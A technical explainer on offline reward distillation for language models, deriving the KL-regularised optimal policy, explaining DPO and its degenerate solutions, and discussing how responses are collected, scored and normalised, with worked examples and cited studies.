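# Distilling Reward Model Scores into a Language Model Offline

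## Background: reward models, reference policies and the optimal policy

Offline reward distillation fine-tunes a language model on numerical scores. A second model, the reward model, scores a fixed collection of responses once, before training starts. The language model then learns from the stored scores by ordinary supervised learning, without generating new responses. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers first used to turn raw text predictors into assistants. It keeps the goal of RLHF but drops its most compute-intensive step, generating and scoring new text throughout training. Most of the methods date from 2024 and 2025.

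### Policies and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Computing the probability of an existing response takes only one run of the model over the text and no sampling, and every offline method relies on this.

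The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Training keeps the model close to π_ref, and the objective below defines how.

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it to human comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), researchers hired about 80 contractors to choose the better summary from pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a reward model to predict their choices.

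The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Each item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative, turns this into

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

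where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes. For each comparison, with y_w the response that the person preferred and y_l the other, training minimises

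−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other under the model, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the model's parameters.

The loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt would change nothing, and the constant could differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 from such a model therefore means little by itself; it means something next to the score of another response to the same prompt. (Some newer reward models learn from absolute ratings instead, and for code the reward may simply be the share of tests passed. Those numbers do carry meaning on their own.)

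### The objective and its optimum

Given a reward model, the obvious aim would be to find the policy with the highest expected score. RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E is over prompts and the responses that the policy π produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a small β permits large changes from π_ref.

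*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the best policy would always give the single top-scoring response. The earlier OpenAI summarisation work supports the first reason. The researchers trained policies with different KL coefficients and had people judge the summaries. Past a certain point, further optimisation against the reward model made the summaries worse.

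This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. First write the KL term out, so that everything sits inside one average over the policy's responses:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, where it joins the denominator:

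minimise E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This looks almost like another KL divergence. The obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not add up to 1 over all responses, so they are not probabilities. Call their sum Z(x), the partition function, and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

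In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The log Z(x) term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimal policy. This derivation assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network has finitely many parameters and can in general only approximate π*.

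The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every term and Z(x) by the same factor. The spread of the rewards does matter, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

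Suppose a prompt has exactly four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Response | Score | Reference probability | exp(score) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 0.644 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.237 |
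| C | 0 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.087 |
| D | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.032 |

The products sum to Z(x) = 2.869, and dividing each product by Z(x) gives the last column. The optimal policy gives A the highest probability but still gives some to the other answers. Its expected score is 1.49 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.44, so the objective is 1.05. A policy that always answered A would have a score of 2 but a divergence of log 4, or 1.39, so its objective would be only 0.61. The reference policy's objective is 0.5. The optimal probability of A rises to 0.865 with β = 0.5 and falls to 0.455 with β = 2.

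Z(x) is easy to compute for four responses but hard for a real language model, whose responses can be any length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) requires the reference probability and score of every possible response.

Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so it can in principle be estimated by sampling, but this fails for small β. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that with β = 0.1 and scores that follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate takes roughly 10⁴⁰ samples. Because of the exponential, a response that scores one point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much at that β, so the average depends almost entirely on responses with scores so high that no sample of practical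 size will contain one. Some methods transform the reward so that Z(x) has a known value, but more commonly, methods eliminate Z(x) from the calculation.

### The implicit reward and DPO

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. It measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's probability, and any policy has one, optimal or not. For the optimal policy, it equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the four-response example, the constant is log 2.869, or 1.054, so the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D under the optimal policy are 0.946, −0.054, −1.054 and −2.054. These are the original scores shifted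 down by the same amount, so they are still one point apart.

The gaps are all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. Put the expression for r into σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the probability that a person prefers y_w, in terms of two policies and nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown π* with the policy under training, π, and minimised the same loss that fits a reward model:

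−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains on a stored set of response pairs, each labelled with the better response, and needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* credits DPO with making it easier to experiment with this stage of training, and lists Llama 3 Instruct and several generations of the open Tülu models among those that used DPO or a variant of it.

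But a label carries less information than the two scores. Suppose that people's choices follow the scores in the example exactly, so that they prefer A to D 95.3% of the time. If the dataset held very many judgments of that pair, the DPO loss would be lowest when the gap in implicit reward was 3, which is correct. But a typical dataset holds one judgment per pair. With the single label "A is better", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows from 3 to 10 to 100. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) links this flaw to degenerate policies. The label also doesn't distinguish this pair from A and B, where the correct gap is 1, whereas the scores give the correct gap for each pair.

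### Online, offline and distilled

The objective can be optimized in several ways. In online training, the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are the best-known algorithms. They have to sample new responses throughout training because the objective is an average over the policy's own responses, which change with every update. This takes considerable compute. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for its 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

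Offline training instead starts from the optimal policy. The equation relating reward to probability holds for every response, regardless of its source, so a model can learn to satisfy it on stored text. Matrenok and colleagues call this "policy fitting", in contrast to the "policy improvement" of PPO and GRPO. DPO fits the policy to labelled pairs, while the other version fits it to scores from a reward model. Iterative methods fall between online and offline training, alternating rounds of sampling and scoring with rounds of training on the resulting batch. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* point out that "on-policy" in reinforcement learning means data from the current model, but that work on preference tuning often uses the term more loosely to include data from the checkpoint where training began. Data that is "on-policy" in this looser sense can still be entirely offline.

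Offline training on scores requires a reward model, which DPO had made unnecessary. This adds little computation. Fisch and colleagues note that the scoring happens once, ahead of time, can run fully in parallel, and is much faster than generating text. The reward model also doesn't have to be the same size as the policy.

The benefit is less obvious if the reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO would have used, because it cannot contain information that the pairs lack. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this case in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled a public dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter "golden" reward model, so that the true preference probabilities were known. They then trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the relabelled pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. The explicit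 model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy, and it judged newly generated responses more accurately. The same data can therefore yield a better estimate of preferences when a model only has to score text, not also write it. The policies were small, at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the preferences came from a model rather than people, so the size of the advantage with human raters and large models remains open.

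The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators on compressing many models into one. In the paper, a large classifier, the teacher, gives every class a probability, and even the small probabilities are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A smaller network, the student, learns more from matching these probabilities, called soft targets, than from the correct answer alone. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146, and the small one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets.

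Offline training on scores follows the same pattern. The reward model is the teacher, its scores are the graded outputs, and the policy is the student, whose implicit reward should come to match the scores. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) uses "reward distillation" for methods that learn from reward differences rather than from preferences. The analogy to Hinton's setting is limited because the reward model can grade responses but cannot write them. People now also often use "distillation" more broadly, for any training on text that a stronger model wrote, with no scores involved.

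In 2015, Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's raw outputs by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, with higher temperatures giving softer targets. They showed that at very high temperatures, matching the probabilities amounts to matching the raw outputs by least squares, provided that the teacher's and student's outputs each average zero on every example. Like the teacher's raw outputs, a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and a student can match either the differences between scores or the probabilities computed from them.

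## Collecting responses and scoring them

A student learns only from responses collected and scored in advance, whether it matches score differences or probabilities. Preparing these responses takes four steps: choosing the prompts, drawing K responses to each, scoring every response, and computing its log-probability under the reference policy. Training never revises the scores or log-probabilities, so an error in either affects every update that uses the response.

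### What the dataset stores

The dataset stores the text of each response, its score r(x, y), and its log-probability under the reference policy, log π_ref(y|x). Training computes the target from the score. The reference log-probability, summed over the response's tokens, is the baseline for the implicit reward. Training needs the text because the policy has to process it again at each step to compute its current log-probability.

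Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1.5 and 0.5, and their log-probabilities under the reference policy are −210 and −245. Partway through training, the policy's log-probabilities for them are −205 and −250. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Their gap of 1 matches the gap between the scores, so this pair needs no further correction. The second response was far less likely from the start, perhaps only because it is longer, and subtracting the reference log-probabilities removes that difference.

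The reference policy and the responses stay fixed, so engineers can compute the reference log-probabilities once and leave the reference model out of memory during training. They need to store the summed log-probabilities at high precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for model weights, has a step size of 2 around −300, so rounding can shift a log-probability by up to 1 and, with β = 0.1, the implicit reward by up to 0.1.

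Collecting scores also takes less work than collecting comparisons when the number of responses, K, is large. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) points out that K responses need only K scorings, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 judgments. Four responses need 4 scorings or 6 comparisons, and sixteen need 16 scorings or 120 comparisons.

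### Where prompts and responses come from

The simplest source of responses is the reference policy itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this source at NVIDIA in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They took 120,000 prompts from lmsys-1M, a collection of a million conversations between members of the public and chatbots. Their reference policy was a Llama 3 base model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct to other prompts from the same collection. They sampled several responses to each prompt from this policy, scored them with the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM, and kept the top response and a random one of the others. They also used this reward model to evaluate the trained policies, treating it as the true judge of quality. This setup compares training methods cleanly because the scores are correct by definition,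 but it cannot show the effect of a faulty scorer.

The same team built a second dataset from synthetic prompts, using the 8-billion-parameter policy. Training on the lmsys prompts led to higher scores on held-out lmsys prompts than training on the synthetic ones. This is a reason to choose prompts like those the model will receive in use, but it doesn't show that real prompts are better in general, since the test prompts also came from lmsys.

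*UltraFeedback*, a widely used public dataset, consists of outside samples. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and sent each to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4. To vary the responses, they added a guiding principle to each request, such as admitting uncertainty. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall score out of 10, which many later methods use as the reward.

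To check the ratings, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other sets of prompts. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so chance agreement would be 33%.

The optimal policy could also produce the responses sampled from the reference policy, since it only reweights what the reference policy already produces. On hard prompts, however, these samples may include no good response. If one response in a hundred is good, a set of four contains a good one about 4% of the time, and a set of 64 about 47%. A stronger model can supply a good response, and the equation relating reward to probability holds for that response too. But if the reference policy would almost never write such a response,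 training the student to fit the response's score may do little to improve what the student actually writes.

Another risk with outside samples is that a model's style becomes a shortcut for quality if the best responses always come from that model. Cui and colleagues therefore included models of several sizes from the same family, whose responses share a style but differ in quality.

Training responses can also come from a mix of sources. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, trained a scorer for mathematics and exam questions on equal numbers of correct student responses, incorrect student responses and correct teacher responses. They worried that a scorer trained only on the teacher's text would misjudge the student's. They then used the scorer for online PPO, not for offline training. Matrenok and colleagues give reference samples a separate role,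 comparing the scores of the training responses with those of the reference samples.

### Kinds of scorer

Bradley-Terry models learn from comparisons, and regression models learn to predict ratings. Both process a response once and output a number, which takes about as much compute as generating a single token. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Human annotators both rated and compared the same responses, and the researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, the best regression model reached 93.0% and the best Bradley-Terry model 92.7%. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the regression model, with some further adjustment, reached 94.1%, the top result among more than 140 models in October 2024.

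Regression and Bradley-Terry reward models rank responses about equally well, but their scores mean different things. The regression model was trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its scores mostly stay in that range and keep that meaning. The 94.1% Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on the benchmark's responses. A developer could use the regression model to discard every response scoring below 3, but could use the Bradley-Terry model only to choose among responses to the same prompt. Nemotron-4-340B-RM, NVIDIA's scorer for the lmsys prompts, is a regression model, as is the open model ArmoRM.

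A language model judge, such as GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, writes its reasons before it gives a rating. This can take hundreds of tokens per response, but the developer can set the criteria in plain words and read the explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained judges of this type to choose between two responses, and none scored above 90.0% on RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 86.7% without special training. These results are from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since.

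For code and mathematics, a program can score responses by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. These scores don't depend on anyone's taste, but a pass-or-fail score is coarse. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, four sampled responses will all get the same score in 66% of cases, leaving no difference to learn from.

An answer checker also needs a correct answer to check against. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had none, so they asked the teacher each question repeatedly at low sampling temperatures. They treated an answer as correct if it made up more than 70% of the results, and otherwise counted the question as one the teacher could not solve. Because a checker doesn't detect when a student reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, they trained their scorer to rank the teacher's correct responses above the student's.

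### Cutting four scores down to one pair

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so using it on scored data means discarding some of the data. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method, which the developers of the Zephyr chatbot applied to UltraFeedback. It takes the highest-scoring of the four responses to a prompt as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser.

One UltraFeedback prompt asks for the best time to take vitamin D. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to the response from Falcon-40B-Instruct, a 4 to its own, and a 5 to those from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. If these were the final scores, the recipe would pick one of the 5s as the winner. A third of the time the loser would be the other 5, and the label would record a preference where the scores show none. Otherwise the loser would be the 4 or the 3, and the label would not record whether the gap was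 one point or two. Four scores contain three independent gaps, and the label keeps at most the direction of one. The recipe also discards half the responses. Chen and colleagues found that using more responses helped somewhat, as the average result of their own score-based methods rose from 81.9 with two responses per prompt to 83.5 with four.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a small example of the consequences in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. If three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the labels only place the first two above the third, any split of probability between the first two fits the labels equally well. Sun and colleagues also cut their data to one pair per prompt, but their method uses the two scores as well as the order, so it can distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 9. It still discards the other responses.

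UltraFeedback loses information even earlier, when it reduces several aspects of quality to a single label. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random pairs from the paired version of the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM, agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained to assess safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The paper presents this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that the single label hides. But none of UltraFeedback's four ratings measures safety, so keeping all four would not have been enough to reveal the trade-off.

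### Offset, scale, saturation and noise

Scores from a Bradley-Terry model include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Subtracting the prompt's mean score removes it. When a prompt has K > 2 responses, Sun and colleagues subtract the mean of the other K − 1 scores from each score, which gives the same values multiplied by K/(K − 1). Methods that use only the difference between two scores don't need either subtraction.

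The unit of measurement is also arbitrary, and it is harder to choose. The table shows three normalisations of two sets of scores, where the gaps between scores are a hundred times smaller in the second set. The quantile normalisation uses the same four responses as its reference samples.

| Normalisation | Scores 2, 1, 0, −1 | Scores 4.02, 4.01, 4.00, 3.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 |
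| Subtract the mean, divide by the prompt's standard deviation | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Replace each score by its quantile | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |

Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gives every prompt the same influence, but it also creates large score gaps between nearly equal responses, whose order may be mostly noise. A single scaling factor for the whole dataset avoids inflating these differences. Sun and colleagues multiply all scores by a constant η. Because β also sets the scale, the optimal policy depends only on the ratio η/β. But if the dataset has a few outliers, such as scores near −30, dividing all scores by its standard deviation can shrink the differences among good responses almost to nothing.

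Matrenok and colleagues replace each response's score with its quantile, the share of reference samples for the same prompt that score no higher. The quantile always lies between 0 and 1, and it stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores or they are all multiplied by a positive number. However, it does not preserve the size of the differences between scores, and with n reference samples it can only be a multiple of 1/n.

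Rescaling cannot restore a difference that the scorer did not record. Ratings saturate at the top of their scale, as with the two 5s for vitamin D. In Wang and colleagues' data, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who had to choose still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, but large gaps correspond to nearly the same preference probability (99.3% for a gap of 5 and 99.8% for a gap of 6), so the comparisons barely constrain the size of those gaps.

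Annotators introduce noise into the data. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge how much better one response was than the other. Agreement among the raw judgments was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which people still disagreed or showed no clear preference. Agreement rose to 0.878, though part of the increase is automatic because the filter removes disagreements that the measure counts.

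It helps to give a language model judge all the responses to a prompt in one request. Cui and colleagues did this for the aspect ratings but not for the overall scores, and trained a reward model with each. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which neither model had trained on, the model with aspect ratings predicted human choices 65.2% of the time and the one with overall scores 62.0%. They suggest that joint scoring makes the judge's standard more consistent, but the aspect ratings are also more detailed, which might explain some or all of the difference.

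A stored dataset lets people look for plain mistakes before training. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted UltraFeedback's responses by overall score and found that some with a perfect 10 had very negative critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. For its own model, Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the aspect ratings.

### When accurate scores barely differ

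A scorer can rank every response correctly and still be poor for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, meaning that the scores vary little across responses drawn from the policy for a given prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are close together. For example, a scorer might give very low scores to nonsense that the policy never writes and almost identical scores to everything the policy does write. Its ranking could be perfect and its overall range wide, but its reward variance for this policy would be close to zero.

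Online policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, raise or lower a response's probability according to how far its score is from the policy's average. If all the likely responses score close to the average, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they proved that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a single good response a much higher score than the rest. The best scorer can differ from policy to policy, because the variance depends on which responses the policy is likely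 to produce.

The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM instead of human judgment as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but kept in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

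| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, even the unsqueezed ground truth did worse than one of the learned scorers. Across the five learned scorers and the squeezed one, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only six scorers and one was built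 to be perfectly accurate with low variance. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, since with the learned scorers the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

The theory covers policies that train on their own samples. Razin and colleagues leave methods like DPO and rejection sampling as an open question, but they show that the result fails for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N depends only on how the scorer ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal. The same reasoning suggests that the variance of the scores matters little to any offline method that uses them only to select responses.

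Methods that fit the size of the gaps behave differently. If a student matches score differences by least squares, a small gap makes its first update small, as in online training, but the target is also close. If training could adjust the implicit reward gap directly, each step would close a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so a target of 0.01 would take as many steps as a target of 1. With small gaps, training would not stall, but it would end with a policy very close to the reference.

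Offline, multiplying the scores by a constant or lowering β moves the target by a known amount. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary online experiments, multiplying the scores did not change the outcome. They think this was probably because the gradient estimates from sampled responses were mostly noise, which grew along with the scores. Offline targets don't depend on new samples, but they do contain the scorer's errors, so the spread of the scores matters mainly relative to those errors. If two responses' scores differ by 0.02 and the typical error is 0.05, multiplying by 50 gives a gap of 1 with an error of 2.5.

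The dependence on the policy does carry over, and responses from other models can hide it. UltraFeedback may contain responses from GPT-4 and Pythia-12B to the same prompt, and a scorer that easily tells those apart may still be unable to separate two responses from the student. In the table, the scorer that learned only from UltraFeedback responses ranked 76.2% of those pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's own. A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling a few responses per prompt from the reference policy, scoring them, and comparing the spread of the scores with the disagreement between two scorers on a common scale.

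## Matching score differences between pairs of responses

Once two responses to a prompt have scores, the most direct training target is the difference between them. Fisch and colleagues train the policy until the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses equals the gap between their scores. Write the score gap as

s = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the policy's implicit reward gap as

g = β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)).

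The loss for the pair is (s − g)², and training minimises its average over the dataset.

As in DPO, the β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt, so the optimal policy has g = s. Unlike DPO's loss, the squared loss needs no preference labels, because swapping y₁ and y₂ flips the sign of both s and g and leaves the loss unchanged. Any two stored responses to a prompt can therefore be paired, even if their scores are equal. In that case the target is g = 0, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as under the reference policy.

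### What one update does

Only g depends on the policy's parameters, and π_ref is frozen, so the gradient of the loss is

−2β(s − g) (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)).

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The update raises the log-probability of y₁ relative to that of y₂ if g is below s, and lowers it if g is above s. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so g = 0 and the error is the whole score gap.

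Responses A and D in the four-response example have scores of 2 and −1, so s = 3. With β = 1, the factor 2β(s − g) is 6 at the start, when g = 0, then falls to 2 at g = 2 and zero at g = 3. The DPO gradient multiplies the same difference of log-probability gradients by βσ(−g) instead, where y₁ is the preferred response. That factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at g = 2 and 0.05 at g = 3. It keeps shrinking as g grows but never reaches zero or changes sign, so DPO keeps increasing g, though more and more slowly.

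The squared loss is more sensitive to outliers than DPO because its factor grows with the error, while DPO's never exceeds β. A pair whose scores differ by 30 starts with a factor of 60, and a few such pairs can dominate a batch.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Fisch and colleagues proved that a policy that minimises this loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective, for any positive β. The argument is short. The optimal policy matches every gap, so it has a loss of zero, and any other minimiser must match every gap too. For such a policy, the score minus the implicit reward is the same number c(x) for all responses to a prompt. Rearranging gives

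π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − c(x))/β).

Since the probabilities sum to 1, exp(c(x)/β) must equal Z(x), so the policy is π*. This argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, so the scores can also come from a regression model or from unit tests.

The theorem assumes that the data distribution gives every possible pair of responses a non-zero probability, but no finite dataset contains them all. For example, suppose the dataset contains only the pair A and D. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the loss is zero whenever A is 20.1 times as likely as D. The optimal policy meets this condition, giving A a probability of 0.644 and D 0.032. But so does a policy that gives A 0.0953, D 0.00474 and C the remaining 0.9, and its expected score is only 0.19, worse than the reference policy's 0.5. Although the theorem doesn't guarantee it, training is more likely to end near the optimal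 policy, because it starts from the reference policy and because a network that learns to prefer A to D will usually treat similar responses similarly.

In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) consider an exact fit on every response far too much to expect from supervised learning. They assume only a small average error on the training distribution, so their guarantee applies only to policies that the training data covers.

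The other conditions are milder. The reference policy must give every response a non-zero probability, which a language model does in principle, since its output layer never assigns a token exactly zero. Rewards must be finite, because a rule that scores forbidden text at minus infinity would create an infinite score difference that the policy could never match. Rewards must also be deterministic, but a language model judge may rate the same response differently the second time. Storing one score per response removes the randomness from training, but the stored score keeps the random error of a single rating. Averaging several ratings would help, since the objective depends only on the expected reward.

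### Why DPO has degenerate solutions

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to pairs with unanimous preferences. If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry formula needs σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability at any β. Small samples can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y and a dataset holds three judgments, all three favour y 51% of the time. Datasets usually hold only one judgment per pair, which is always unanimous.

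The gap can become infinite without the preferred response becoming likely. Fisch and colleagues described all the DPO solutions for the case where no response in the dataset is both preferred and rejected, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probability goes to zero, as long as the preferred ones keep some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to any text, including text outside the dataset.

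Suppose the reference policy gives each of two long responses a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and training lowers the preferred one to 10⁻⁴⁰ and the rejected one to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With β = 0.1, g is 13.8 and the DPO loss is only one millionth, even though the preferred response has become ten billion times less likely. A different β would only change how fast training moves toward this outcome.

If the scores differ by 3, the squared loss for the same policy is 117, and the next update narrows the gap. Matching score differences removes the infinite ratio, but it doesn't determine how large the two probabilities are. A policy that gave the responses probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁵³ would match the score difference almost exactly.

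The reward model's loss has the same infinite optimum on unanimous pairs, but its scores stay finite because developers regularise reward models, which in practice underfit such pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to the robustness of ordinary RLHF. DPO loses it by skipping the reward model, and distillation restores it. The protection therefore depends on how well the reward model is trained, since a badly overfitted one would pass on enormous, though finite, score differences to the language model.

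Fisch and colleagues also studied a bag-of-words policy, which picks each word independently. For one pair of equally long responses that differ in the counts of more than one word, they proved that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. The probability moves to text that repeats the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the other.

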